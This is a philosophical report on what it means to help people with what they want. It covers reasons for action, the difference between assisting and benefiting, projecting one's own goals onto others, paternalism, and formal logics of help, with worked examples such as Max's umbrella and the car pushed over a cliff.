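# Helping people with what they want: attributing reasons and the danger of projecting goals

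## Acting for a reason, helping and projecting: the basic ideas

People often help others get what they want, whether by holding a door or recommending a surgeon. To do so, they need some idea of what the other person wants, which can come from what that person says or does, or only from what the helper would want in the same position. Philosophers study the subject under the headings of reasons for action, well-being and paternalism. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals, and economists study what people do when they control someone else's options. Designers of recommender systems and AI assistants face the same problem when they build software to infer what a user prefers.

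One argument connects these fields. Someone can help people with what they want only if what those people do or say expresses reasons of their own. If it expresses none, a would-be helper can only change them or serve some other standard, such as health or the helper's own idea of a good life.

Most of the words in that argument need some care, beginning with "reasons".

### Max takes an umbrella

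Max picks up an umbrella on his way out into the rain. Why? Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, a paper on how toddlers come to help other people, consider three answers:

- He is taking it in order to stay dry.
- He is taking it because he wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will let him.
- He is taking it because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it.

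All of these are ordinary answers, and on a wet morning all of them are true. "In order to stay dry" gives Max's goal and leaves the listener to infer the rest. The answer about wanting and believing gives a pair of mental states that together lead him to act. Developmental psychologists tend to treat this as the full explanation and the goal as shorthand for it. The answer about unpleasantness gives two facts about the world rather than anything in Max's mind. One fact makes an outcome worth having, and the other connects the umbrella to that outcome.

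Roessler and Perner think that this last answer is close to how Max himself would reason. At the door he thinks about the rain and the umbrella, and hardly at all about his own beliefs. If the umbrella has a large hole in it, he has no good reason to take it, even if he firmly believes he does. But people cannot act on facts they are unaware of, so Roessler and Perner add a clause to the explanation: getting wet would be unpleasant and the umbrella would prevent it, *as he realizes*. They also suggest that small children can make sense of an action by seeing what is good about it, well before they understand what a belief is.

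In *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, Fogal thinks we don't have to choose between different answers to the question of why someone acted. If Sasha leaves early, we can say that she left because a storm was coming, to avoid the storm, or because she thought a storm was coming, and on Fogal's view these answers complement one another. That seems right for a helper, except that the answers may not all be true when the person is mistaken. Suppose the rain stopped an hour ago, but Max has not looked out of the window. He is still taking the umbrella to stay dry, and he still believes he needs it, but we can no longer say that he is taking it because it is raining. A friend helps him more by telling him about the weather than by running upstairs to fetch the umbrella. To see this, the friend has to distinguish Max's goal from his belief.

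### A person's own reason and a good reason

In this report, a reason for action is a consideration in light of which a person acts. It is the person's *own* reason when it moves them. A *normative* reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister, the Chancellor, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it and may also be what motivates the Chancellor. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would have the same merits, but an aide who wanted to help her would have different work to do.

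A person's own reason can also be no good at all. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so nothing favours killing her, even if infidelity could favour a murder. Her supposed infidelity was still Othello's reason, so we can attribute a reason to someone without approving of it.

People usually see something good in what they are doing, and many philosophers think this is part of acting for a reason. The encyclopedia adapts Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on a radio because he is simply disposed to, and sees nothing good in doing so. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. Others reply that people who smash a malfunctioning appliance in a rage may see nothing good in it either, yet they act intentionally. It is hard to say what would count as helping the man with the radio. Giving him a second radio would produce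 more of the behaviour, but it is far from clear that it would benefit him.

### Ends, means and two sorts of aim

An end is what a person is trying to bring about, rather than the means they choose; "goal" and "aim" mean the same here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count ends among the reasons that move people. On this view, someone's goal may be to grow vegetables, but their reasons for digging up the lawn are facts or supposed facts, perhaps that shop tomatoes taste of nothing. Fogal is willing to call goals reasons of a "teleological" kind. The distinction matters more than the label because it is useful to a helper. Two neighbours may both want a vegetable patch, one for the tomatoes and the other for the exercise, but only the first would be just as pleased with the address of a good greengrocer.

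An end can also be a means to a further end. Max takes the umbrella to stay dry, and he may want to stay dry to look presentable at an interview.

A helper learns about a person's aims in two main ways. A person's *stated* aims are what they say they want, and their *implied* aims are what an observer infers they want from what they do. For example, an onlooker who takes someone's groping under a table as an attempt to pick up a pen has identified an implied aim. Very young children can do this too. Roessler and Perner quote the psychologists Warneken and Tomasello, who report that infants of 14 to 18 months will return an object that an adult has dropped and is reaching for.

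Part of the skill is asking what would make the action sensible. In an experiment that Roessler and Perner discuss, an adult switches on a light by pressing the switch with his head. Toddlers who watch him tend to use their heads too, unless his hands are busy holding a blanket around himself. On the usual interpretation, they assume that an adult with free hands must have some good reason to use his head, whereas an adult holding a blanket does so only because his hands are occupied.

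An observer has to infer implied aims, and one action can fit several of them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who hoovers early in the morning, perhaps because there will be no time later, perhaps to annoy an inconsiderate neighbour with the noise, or both. A housemate who offers to do the hoovering in the evening would help with the first aim but frustrate the second. Asking would settle the matter if the answer were honest. But stated aims can mislead too, because people say what is polite or what they think they ought to want, and few would admit to wanting to annoy a neighbour.

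### Assisting, benefiting and changing

In everyday English, "helping" someone can mean assisting them, which is contributing to a goal they have, or benefiting them, which is making them better off by some standard, whether or not it is their own. The word covers both because they often go together.

Roessler and Perner use the example of a frog to distinguish what is good for Max from what is good according to Max. If Max were a frog, getting wet would be pleasant for him. If Millie is a frog and Max is not, rain is good for her and bad for him, and they need not disagree about anything. What is good for Max is a fact about how things go for him, while what is good according to Max is his opinion, which may be wrong. Someone who sets out to benefit Max considers what is good for him, but someone who sets out to assist him has to start from something he is trying to do.

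Assisting a friend can conflict sharply with benefiting them. In *Helping Friends*, Tiberius describes Liam, who is marrying someone controlling and unappreciative who seems to everyone to be making him unhappy. A friend who helps book the venue assists Liam, but talking him out of the wedding may well benefit him. Tiberius finds it very unclear what she should do for him, and she points out that an attempt to help can come across as insulting or condescending.

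Neither word depends on the helper's motive. A removal firm, for example, assists its customers for money. Altruism in the strict sense does require acting for the other's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from a looser use that covers any behaviour that benefits others, such as a mother bear defending her cubs.

Helping in a weaker sense need not involve any relation to a person. Everyone who uses a staircase helps to wear down the steps. A surgeon who implants a pacemaker helps a heart to keep the blood moving, but a heart does not act for reasons, so in Roessler and Perner's terms helping it is not yet helping *someone*. The surgeon does also help the patient, who probably asked for the operation. A toddler who fetches the dropped pen, by contrast, is responding to an adult's attempt to get it, and she helps him with what he is doing.

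Finally, people's behaviour can be changed without assisting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes an experiment in an office where workers were supposed to pay for their coffee. The experimenters hung a painting of eyes above the coffee pot, and payments rose. Most of the workers questioned about the painting had either not noticed it or not connected it with paying. The painting gave them no new reason to pay. Some may have meant to pay all along and kept forgetting, in which case the painting happened to serve a goal they had, but the method did not require anyone to find out whether they had it.

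### Projection

Projection is assuming, without evidence, that another person shares your goals, tastes or ideals. The Conversation's *When we really want something we assume everyone else does too* gives the example of a shopper set on buying blueberries for a pie who supposes that everyone else in the store might be there for blueberries. In the research behind the article, people strongly committed to a goal were more likely to project it onto strangers they thought were similar to themselves. The effect fades once people have got what they wanted. Ahn et al. (2015) measured how far people at a cinema, on a commuter train and in a grocery store attributed their own goals to nearby strangers.

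Assuming that others want what we want is not a foolish first guess. Most people dislike getting soaked, so someone who dislikes it has a fair chance of being right about the next person. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reviews earlier findings that people overestimate how much others share their opinions, traits and preferences, but also that they use themselves as a starting point for learning about others, and that the effect of this starting point can wear off as evidence comes in. The guess becomes a problem when people never check it against evidence, or keep it despite evidence against it. Someone who presses an umbrella on Millie the frog is projecting, and he may leave quite sure that he has helped her.

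### Paternalism

Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for the sake of what the intervener thinks is good for that person. A projecting helper thinks he is serving the other person's aims, which a paternalist need not think.

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a stricter analysis with three conditions. First, the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy. Second, the intervener acts without that person's consent, which includes cases where the person doesn't know about the act. Third, the intervener acts only because he believes that doing so will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to pin down. For example, if a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot use them, it is unclear whether she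 has limited his liberty. The broader definition includes the word "bypassing" to cover such cases.

*Means paternalism* overrides a person's choice of means to serve the person's own end. *Ends paternalism* overrides the end in favour of one the intervener thinks better. Dworkin, who calls them weak and strong paternalism, illustrates the first with seatbelts. If a person really prefers safety to convenience, a law that forces them to buckle up corrects their means. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to greater safety, a helmet law overrides his end. In Dworkin's clearest pair of cases, one man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. A means paternalist may hold him back, since he is wrong about the facts. Another man tries to jump because he believes it is important to be spontaneous, and the means paternalist has to let him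 go because he has made no factual mistake.

These examples depend heavily on the word "really". Someone who wants to correct only another person's means has to know that person's end, and someone who projects their own goals can easily get it wrong while feeling certain. Identifying the end is even harder when one end serves another. If we describe the motorcyclist's end as a long and happy life, the helmet law looks like a correction of means, but if we describe it as riding bareheaded this afternoon, any interference goes against his end.

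Projection and paternalism can also occur in the same act. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) made some participants choice architects, who decide which options another person may choose from. These participants often removed impatient options, as if to bring others' choices into line with their own aspirations.

### What sort of evidence bears on the argument

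The central argument is about what helping *is*, so no experiment could refute it on its own. Philosophers test it with cases. To refute it, an opponent would have to describe someone who acts for no reasons at all but whom others can still help with what he wants.

Observation also shows how much the argument matters in practice, which depends on how often helpers mistake the other person's aim and whether anyone minds when they do. Experiments show how well people read one another's goals, and what they do when they control someone else's options. Surveys and field studies of patients, aid recipients and disabled people make it possible to compare what helpers supplied with what those people wanted. Mathematical modellers infer a person's aims from their choices, and their work shows how much they must assume about how people choose before they can infer any aim. Recommenders and AI assistants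 add records of the same inference in daily use, where a designer may have little more to go on than a click.

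## The argument that assistance needs an aim of the person's own

The argument has four premises:

1. To assist people is to contribute to an end that they hold.
2. People hold an end only if they have a reason of their own for pursuing it.
3. People's own reasons show in what they do or say.
4. Anything else that a helper does for people either changes them or serves a standard that they need not share.

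Premises 1 to 3 imply that nobody can assist people whose words and actions express no reasons of their own. Given premise 4, anyone who tries to help them can only change them or serve some other standard.

Both conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects them has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a definition, so an opponent could object only that the distinction it draws isn't worth drawing. The other three premises could be false.

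### Helping a heart and helping a person

A surgeon who implants a pacemaker helps a heart in what Roessler and Perner call a "merely causal" sense. They contrast this with personal helping, in which the helper responds to a person and that person's purpose.

A heart has something like a goal, in that it beats in order to pump blood, but this describes its function. Roughly, animals have hearts because pumping blood benefited their ancestors.

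Roessler and Perner reject the theory that a toddler who watches an adult reach for a pen sees a hand movement with a function. They compare this to the way a biologist sees a heartbeat, and object that a child who saw only a function would not see anyone to help.

A helper can promote the outcome a person wants without helping that person. Suppose a woman is struggling with a jammed window in a stuffy room. A man who opens the other window lets in the air she wants, but he doesn't help her with what she is doing, as he would if he freed the catch. Roessler and Perner think that the value of the outcome can give a bystander a reason to do either, and that toddlers who help adults act on a reason to help them with what they are doing.

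According to Chisholm and Zimmerman (1996), in *On The Logic of Intentional Help*, a short note on whether human beings can help God, a helper needs to understand very little. If Jones helps Robinson to do something, they write, then Robinson at least "knows what he's doing", whether or not Jones does. Their example is a scientist whose published research helped to create a bomb that he adamantly opposed. The scientist unwittingly helped the manufacturer to create the bomb, but the manufacturer did not help the scientist to create it, although both contributed, because the scientist was never trying to create one. This supports the argument, since only the person who receives the help needs to have the aim.

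### A formula for successful help

Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, build the same one-sided requirement into a formula. They use a kind of logic that describes actions by their results and leaves out time and method. Their definition is:

[a:b]γ = E_a(A_b γ → γ) ∧ A_b γ

The symbols have these meanings:

- γ (gamma) is a state of affairs, such as a child having food in his mouth.
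- A_b γ means that b tries to bring γ about.
- E_a, placed before a statement, means that a brings it about that the statement is true.
- The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".
- [a:b]γ means that a successfully helps b to bring γ about.

Agent a successfully helps agent b when a brings it about that γ happens if b tries for it, and b does try.

The word "successfully" follows from the logic's rule that whatever someone brings about is the case. So if a helps b, it is true that γ happens if b tries. Since b does try, γ happens.

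If b never tries, the second half of the formula is false and a has not helped b, even if a has everything ready. In this logic, "if b tries, then γ" is true whenever b does not try, so a could make it true by discouraging b from trying. The second half of the formula also excludes this case, which nobody would call help.

Bottazzi and Troquard also leave out the principle, included in many logics of action, that someone who tries to bring something about also tries to bring about whatever follows from it. Under this principle, someone trying to get a letter into the postbox is also trying to get it into the postbox or the fire, so a friend could help her by burning it. Leaving the principle out avoids attributing this broader aim to her.

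Their main example comes from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. The boy sometimes missed his mouth, so Elgesem watched the whole meal, ready to put the food in himself. He argued that when the boy succeeded, the boy brought it about that he had food in his mouth, even though Elgesem would otherwise have put it there.

Bottazzi and Troquard add that the father was helping throughout, because the boy was trying to get food into his mouth and his father had made sure that food would get there if he tried. They call the help "decisive" when the boy misses his mouth. They still count it as help when he succeeds on his own, although it then makes no difference to the result.

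Ordinary speakers might disagree. If the boy finished the bowl without a miss, most people would say that his father had been ready to help but had not needed to. The argument doesn't depend on settling this, because the boy is trying to eat either way. It would matter much more if the boy turned his head away. He would then no longer be trying to eat, and a father who fed him anyway would be acting for the sake of the boy's nutrition or to keep to a schedule. Bottazzi and Troquard point out that in Elgesem's story nobody feeds the boy against his will.

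Whether the father's spoonful helps the boy also depends on what γ stands for. If the boy only wants food, the spoonful gives him what he wants. If he wants to feed himself, as one-year-olds often seem to, γ has to be "the boy gets the food in by his own hand", and the spoonful prevents it.

Knowing what someone is trying to do is not enough for helping them. In another of Bottazzi and Troquard's examples, a driver in rush-hour traffic tries to move into the left lane, and the driver already there speeds up slightly to close the gap. The second driver has read the first one's aim correctly and responds to every attempt. The formula for what he does is almost the same as the formula for help:

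E_L(A_R γ → ¬γ) ∧ A_R γ

Here R is the driver who wants to change lanes, L is the driver in his way, and ¬ means "not". L brings it about that if R tries to get into the lane, R does not get in.

### The car over the cliff

So far b really has been trying, but helpers act on what they believe about other people. Bottazzi and Troquard illustrate the difference with a Norwegian television advertisement for a chocolate bar. A man finishes a run on a mountain road and leans against his sports car, parked near a cliff, to stretch. Another man drives past in a truck, eating the chocolate bar. He thinks the runner is trying to move the car, so he stops and pushes it over the edge.

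To describe this, replace "b tries" with "a believes that b tries" in both halves of the formula:

E_a(Bel_a A_b γ → γ) ∧ Bel_a A_b γ

Let γ be "the car goes over the cliff". If the truck driver believes that the runner is trying to push the car over, he brings it about that the car goes over. He does believe this, so the car goes over. The proof has the same two steps as before, but it no longer contains anything about what the runner is doing. Neither of them wanted the outcome for its own sake. The runner wanted to stretch his legs, and the truck driver wanted the car to go over only because he thought the runner did.

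Bottazzi and Troquard see "an aspect of helping behavior" in the scene, and they call help of this kind subjective. They apply the same formula to the toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's experiments, who open a cabinet for an adult who may only be pretending to struggle with it. This fairly describes the helper's state of mind, but assisting means contributing to an end that the other person holds. The runner held no such end, so the truck driver tried to assist him and failed completely.

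False beliefs need not do this much damage. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a lamp with three buttons, which lights only when button 1 is down together with at least one of the other two. Person b has button 3 and presses it when she wants light. Person a has buttons 1 and 2, does not care about the lamp for himself, and may be wrong about whether b is trying to light it. He can follow three different policies, with these results:

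| What a does | b tries and a notices | b tries and a does not notice | b does not try, but a believes she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses 1 | Light | Light | Dark |
| Always presses 1, and adds 2 when he believes b is trying | Light | Light | Light |
| Presses 1 only when he believes b is trying | Light | Dark | Dark |

The truck driver followed the policy in the middle row. He relied on his belief instead of the runner's effort, so the car went over without any push from the runner. If he had put his shoulder to the car and waited for the runner to heave, he would have discovered his mistake at once.

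The man who always keeps button 1 down needs no belief about b, and the light comes on exactly when she wants it. A gift of money can work similarly. Bottazzi and Troquard count a donation to hurricane victims as help, and the victims can spend it on ends the donor has never heard of. So the argument requires the other person to have an aim and the help to let them pursue it, but the helper need not know what the aim is.

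### Whether the other person must accept the help

The runner never agreed to any help, which may seem to be what went wrong. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela made agreement part of his definition of helping, in a 2000 book that Bottazzi and Troquard quote. He holds that a helps b to achieve a goal if and only if a intends to contribute to b's achieving it, a carries out this intention, b accepts this, and b acquired the goal autonomously. The last condition excludes a robber who "helps" a frightened cashier to empty the till.

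Tuomela himself thought the definition too strong. Bottazzi and Troquard keep something like the clause about autonomy, since b's attempt has to be b's own, but they drop the acceptance requirement because people can benefit from help they don't know about and can receive help they don't want. They also cite an experiment in which an adult asked three-year-olds for something ill-suited to the adult's ultimate goal, and the children overrode the request and did what they thought was best, without the adult's agreement.

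They also do not require the helper to intend to help. In their football example, an attacker trying to score takes a shot that goes in because it bounces off a defender.

The football example is weaker than the others. The defender contributed to the attacker's end, so he assisted him in a thin sense, but he was hardly responding to the attacker or his purpose. In Roessler and Perner's terms, the deflection looks like merely causal help that happened to benefit a person. The case for dropping the acceptance requirement does not depend on this example, because someone who quietly pays off a friend's parking fine has helped the friend keep his car, even if the friend never finds out.

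Whether a person accepts help is still evidence of what she wants. If a woman on the stairs waves away a stranger who reaches for her suitcase, she may want to manage by herself, or to keep strangers away from her luggage. If he carries it up anyway, he contributes at most to a version of her aim that leaves out whatever conflicts with his offer.

Acceptance has a larger role in joint activities. Tuomela (1993) argued in *What is Cooperation?* that an unplanned extra contribution becomes part of a joint action only if the people involved mutually believe that they accept it. He also noted that some joint activities leave little room for help. A chess player can help an opponent set up the board, but cannot help them play well while both are trying to win.

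### Shared aims

Joint action raises another doubt about whose aim a helper serves. In *Helping others in interaction*, Salice and Satne (2020) imagine two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who decide to write a paper together. Simon gets stuck on his half and Alba sorts it out. She does it to get *her* paper written, knowing that this serves Simon's goal too. Salice and Satne call this indirect help. They compare it with making mayonnaise while knowing that it will wreck the kitchen. The cook makes the mess intentionally, but making it wasn't the cook's aim. If Alba is also fond of Simon, or worried about her reputation in the department, she may also intend to help him, which makes her help direct.

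In their other story, Alba and Simon live in an alpine village that decides to build a bridge. Alba missed the meeting and has no particular desire for a bridge, but she takes the village's decision as a reason to do her part. Her job is to list the materials, and Simon's is to find suppliers. When Simon runs into trouble, Alba helps him. Salice and Satne argue that her help is direct even though neither fondness nor worry about reputation motivates it. She intends to solve *our* problem, which includes Simon's.

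An aim can be a person's own even if they got it from other people, and this matters for the phrase "a reason of their own". Alba did not come up with the idea of the bridge, did not vote for it and would not have missed it. The bridge is still her aim, because the village's decision motivates her.

But if Simon gives up on the paper, Alba can still finish his half, though she is no longer assisting him. Salice and Satne hold that he may not simply give up on the bridge while the village stands by its decision. If he does so anyway, the villagers may blame him, and Alba may find the suppliers in his place, but she is then assisting the village.

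In Salice and Satne's working definition, helping is narrower than assisting in one respect. A helper contributes to the other person's goal *and* expects this to benefit that person. By this definition, the friend who books the venue for Liam's unpromising wedding assists him without helping him.

### Infants, and people who see no point in what they do

The premise that every end comes with a reason is hard to apply at the beginning of life. Elgesem's one-year-old son was trying to eat, and he probably passed Chisholm and Zimmerman's test in some modest way. A newborn who cries from hunger may not be trying to do anything. Yet a parent who picks the baby up is not in the position of a surgeon with a pacemaker, because the parent relates to a person and does that person good. Roessler and Perner give responding to another's distress as a good example of personal helping, and distress is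 not an attempt, so personal helping covers more than assisting. Whether the baby also has an aim that the parent can assist depends on whether crying has stopped being a reflex and become a way of getting something, and there may be no exact day when that happens.

The man who turns on radios without seeing anything good in it raises the same difficulty, this time with an adult. Bottazzi and Troquard's formula has a symbol for trying but none for reasons, and the man is trying to turn on a radio. If his neighbour plugs it in, she seems to have helped him. The premise is therefore too strong as it stands, because an end that someone is pursuing is enough for assistance.

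But the neighbour cannot help him much further. If the radio turns out to be broken, she cannot tell whether a television would do instead, because he did not want the radio for any purpose. A helper can learn from a person's reasons what would count as a substitute, as with the gardener who would be just as pleased with a good greengrocer. Most help beyond finishing a movement for someone depends on knowing this.

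### Wants that do not show

Max is about to leave the house and does not know that it is raining. He has not reached for an umbrella or asked for one. According to Roessler and Perner, the fact that he would dislike getting wet can give *someone else* a reason to tell him about the rain or lend him an umbrella. Under Bottazzi and Troquard's definition, nobody can help him yet, because he is not trying to stay dry.

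That seems too strict. Max has disliked getting wet for years and keeps a lot of umbrellas in his hall. Staying dry is one of his ends even while he is looking for his keys, so a friend who mentions the rain assists him with it. Trying is good evidence that someone has an end, but people have many ends that they are not pursuing at any given moment.

A person may want something without ever showing it. Suppose a guest at a party longs to go home but has neither moved nor spoken. The host, who doesn't know this, announces that the last bus leaves in ten minutes. He has contributed by luck to an end that she holds. This is a counterexample to the premise that people's own reasons show in what they do or say, if we read the premise as a claim about what assisting *is*. The premise is more plausible as a claim about how to assist someone on purpose. A host who wanted to help this guest in particular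 could only have relied on what he himself would want at that hour, and acting on that would be projection.

Someone who only asks for help is already doing something with an aim. Suppose Max, in the bath, calls out for a towel but makes no move to get one himself. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* (Lewis 2018) defines a request as an attempt to create and communicate a reason, though not an obligation, for someone else to act. If asking is itself an attempt, the formula covers Max's case as it stands, because he is trying to get a towel through another person.

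In *What Makes Requests Normative?*, Weltman defends the view that requests only reveal information that bears on what the listener should do, such as that the speaker wants a towel, and do not themselves create reasons. The difference matters most to a helper when a request is insincere, a case that Weltman thinks his view handles better than its rivals. For example, a guest might ask for more of a casserole he dislikes because he wants to please the cook. His request expresses that reason rather than a desire for more casserole, so the cook would help him best by looking pleased and giving him very little.

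So the argument can admit requests, as long as the helper does not assume that the thing requested is the end.

### The unconscious patient

Bottazzi and Troquard open their paper with a list of examples of help, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation on someone who has had a heart attack. Their own definition does not cover this case, because it requires the person helped to be trying to bring something about, and a patient whose heart has stopped is not trying to do anything.

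One reply is that the patient still has ends. People do not lose their plans when they fall asleep, and a woman who collapses on the way to her daughter's graduation presumably wanted to get there. Someone who knows her can assist her based on what she did and said before. A stranger can only guess that she wants to live, as most people do. That is a good guess, but it is not based on anything she has expressed. If he guesses right, he has assisted her much as the host assisted the guest who wanted to go home.

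This way of avoiding the problem isn't available when a patient has never been conscious. A doctor can keep such a patient alive, free of infection and, if the patient has any capacity for pain, free of pain. This may all be good for the patient, but it doesn't further any aim the patient has.

The doctor's case does fit the remaining premise, that a helper without an aim to serve can only change people or serve some other standard. The doctor changes the patient's body and goes by a standard of health. The premises don't show that this is worse than assistance, though the word "only" suggests it. Changing people can even give them aims. A child who has never heard a piano does not want to play one, so an aunt who takes her to a concert is not yet assisting her with music, but she may be later if the child comes to want to play.

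Someone might object that a helper can also serve what a person *would* want with better information or a clearer head. But the helper has to work that out from something. If he starts from what this person has cared about so far, he is still relying on the person's own reasons. Starting from what any sensible person would want brings in a standard of his own, though perhaps a very good one.

The argument supports a narrower claim than its original wording suggested. A helper can assist people only with ends they hold, and one who means to do so needs either evidence of those ends from what they have said or done, or a form of help that leaves the choice of ends to them. These limits apply only to assisting people, which is different from benefiting them. A passer-by who restarts a stranger's heart has very likely done her a great deal of good. Whether it is permissible to benefit people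 without assisting them is a moral question that the definition of assisting cannot settle.

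## How observers attribute reasons, and what follows when they refuse to

Max takes an umbrella as he leaves the house. He may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off rain, or he may want to get soaked and believe that umbrellas attract it. Either would lead him to take the umbrella, so an observer cannot tell which is true just by watching him. She settles on the first explanation because she assumes that Max believes roughly what she does about umbrellas. Helpers who look for evidence of what other people want make such assumptions all the time, usually without noticing.

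### Charity and humanity

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that nobody can understand other people without assumptions of this kind. In one of his examples, two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them admires the handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls look alike except for the position of the smaller mast. Either he has misjudged where the mast stands, or he uses "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch. She could work out his meaning from his belief, or the reverse, but she starts with neither. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, she will probably decide that he uses the word differently, because that interpretation makes his belief about the boat true.

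Attributing reasons to someone rests on an assumption that Davidson called the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the other person is largely consistent, largely right about the world and pursuing things worth wanting, all by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought this assumption was necessary rather than kind, because if nearly all of a person's beliefs seemed false to us, we could not tell what they were about and so would have no grounds for saying that the person had any beliefs.

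An interpreter therefore has to rely on herself to some extent, since she has only her own standards of truth and good sense to apply. Projecting goes further, because it means deciding in advance, for example, that Max doesn't enjoy the rain. An interpreter who assumes only that he is broadly sensible can still find out that he does. Mathematicians who infer preferences from choices need an assumption similar to charity, about how rationally people choose.

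Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, objected in 1973 that charity can lead interpreters to attribute too many true beliefs to people. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with the martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man with a martini glass, but the glass holds water and the man is not a philosopher. The only guest drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, whom Paul has never seen. An interpreter trying to make Paul's remark true would take it to be about the man in the garden. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, she would instead attribute beliefs and desires that relate to one another and to the world much as her own do. She would have made the same mistake in Paul's place, so she concludes that he is wrong about the man he can see.

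The principle of humanity serves a helper better than the principle of charity. When Max takes his umbrella after the rain has stopped, an interpreter who follows charity wants his beliefs to be true, so she might suppose that he needs a sunshade. An interpreter who follows humanity asks what she would think in his place and realises that he hasn't noticed the change. But she can still go wrong by projecting her own goals. If she imagines seeing the sky as Millie the frog sees it, but keeps her own dislike of wet skin, she will offer Millie an umbrella that Millie doesn't want.

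### The man who takes petrol for gin

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. It sounds very odd to say that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Yet if he drinks it, we can explain his action in the ordinary way, by what he wanted and believed.

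Williams resolves this by denying that the man has a reason to drink, while granting that he acts rationally given his false belief. On Williams's account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act will satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin, and if we instead describe him as wanting gin, he is wrong that drinking from this bottle will satisfy that desire.

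So an action can show what someone wants without helping him get it. A guest who smells petrol in the man's glass takes it away and can then find him some gin, whereas a guest who went by his action alone would pass the tonic. The first guest overrides his choice of means for the sake of his own end, without having to decide whether gin is good for him. If there is time, she could instead tell him what is in the bottle.

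A helper can also draw on things the person cares about but has not yet connected with the choice in front of him. Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among the things that give people reasons, and he thinks people discover new reasons by deliberating from them. Someone may lose the desire for a plan when a friend prompts him to imagine more vividly what it would involve.

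This becomes risky when the friend is already sure what the person should conclude. Take a man who needs medicine but persistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. People who insist that he has a reason to take it may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well, and Williams accepts that they may be right. But if they give up that thought and still insist, the reason they mean can't depend on anything he wants. Williams compares the family in Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, who press Owen to join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers, although he hates everything about military life. Williams calls such reasons "external" and doubts that there are any. Philosophers still disagree, but a helper can leave the question open, because even if family honour did give Owen a reason to enlist, signing him up would not help him with what he wants.

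### Reasoning with people and managing them

The guest who takes away the petrol can still treat the man as an equal who made a mistake, and he may thank her or be annoyed. In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will and blame, Strawson (1963) uses such reactions to distinguish two attitudes towards people. The participant attitude is the one we ordinarily take to people we deal with, and it leaves us open to gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. When we take the objective attitude, we see a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

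Strawson draws the contrast using two kinds of excuse. Someone who pleads "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" wants us to stop resenting a particular act, but to go on regarding the agent as we did. The petrol drinker needs only this kind of excuse. Someone who pleads "he's only a child" or "that's purely compulsive behaviour" wants us to regard the agent himself differently.

Strawson thinks we can look objectively at normal adults too, though not for long. We might do this to escape the strains of involvement, to help us make policy, or out of curiosity. A person who does this may feel pity or even some kinds of love. He can talk and negotiate with the other person, but he can only pretend to reason with them.

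Strawson allows for negotiation within the objective attitude, and nobody can negotiate without some idea of what the other side wants. An observer who takes this attitude can therefore still attribute ends. A nurse may know exactly what a confused patient is trying to do and use that knowledge to steer him back to bed, or to get him what he is looking for. But she is no longer open to him changing her mind, so if she has misread him, his protests will look to her like more of the behaviour she is managing.

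Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, argues that taking the objective stance toward people disempowers them even when it is justified, because one side imposes it and the other loses standing. She does not conclude that it is always worse than the participant stance, since it can shield people from blame for what they could not control, and participants can also be cruel, as when they publicly shame someone. But she holds that a person who takes the objective stance without good reason wrongs the other.

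### Explaining someone instead of answering them

A listener can set aside a person's stated reasons without going as far as the objective attitude. In *When to Psychologize?*, Flowerree examines explanations such as "you really did that because you're hungry" or "because you're biased". Suppose Jim turns Kimi down for a job because she is aggressive and loud, then hires Chad because he is aggressive and loud. An observer may conclude that Kimi's sex made the difference, though Jim would sincerely deny it. The observer has replaced the reason Jim gave, but can still blame him for the one she attributes to him.

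Flowerree thinks that psychologizing a sincere speaker wrongs her if the explanation is false, even when the listener keeps it to himself, because he has stopped treating her reasons as hers. But if we never psychologized anyone, we would ignore that people get tired and deceive themselves. Flowerree's rule is that we may psychologize someone when we are in a position to know that their stated reason is not what moves them. The rule doesn't require us to know this already, because then we would have to psychologize the person before we were allowed to.

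Two of Flowerree's cases show how the rule works:

- Sarah tells her employee Brad that his work is below standard, and he decides that she is just "hormonal".
- A woman insists on a restaurant an hour away, and her partner, who knows that she gets dangerously low blood sugar without realising it, suggests a bite of a granola bar.

Both explanations appeal to bodily states that can affect people's judgment, but Flowerree argues that they differ in reliability. The partner relies on long experience of this particular woman, while Brad relies on a stereotype with a terrible track record.

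The partner's record should be read carefully, though, because a man who blamed every disagreement on hunger could count each one as a success. His experience is evidence only if she tends to agree, after eating, that she had not really wanted to drive for an hour. If she eats the granola bar and still wants that restaurant, he has to go back to discussing restaurants.

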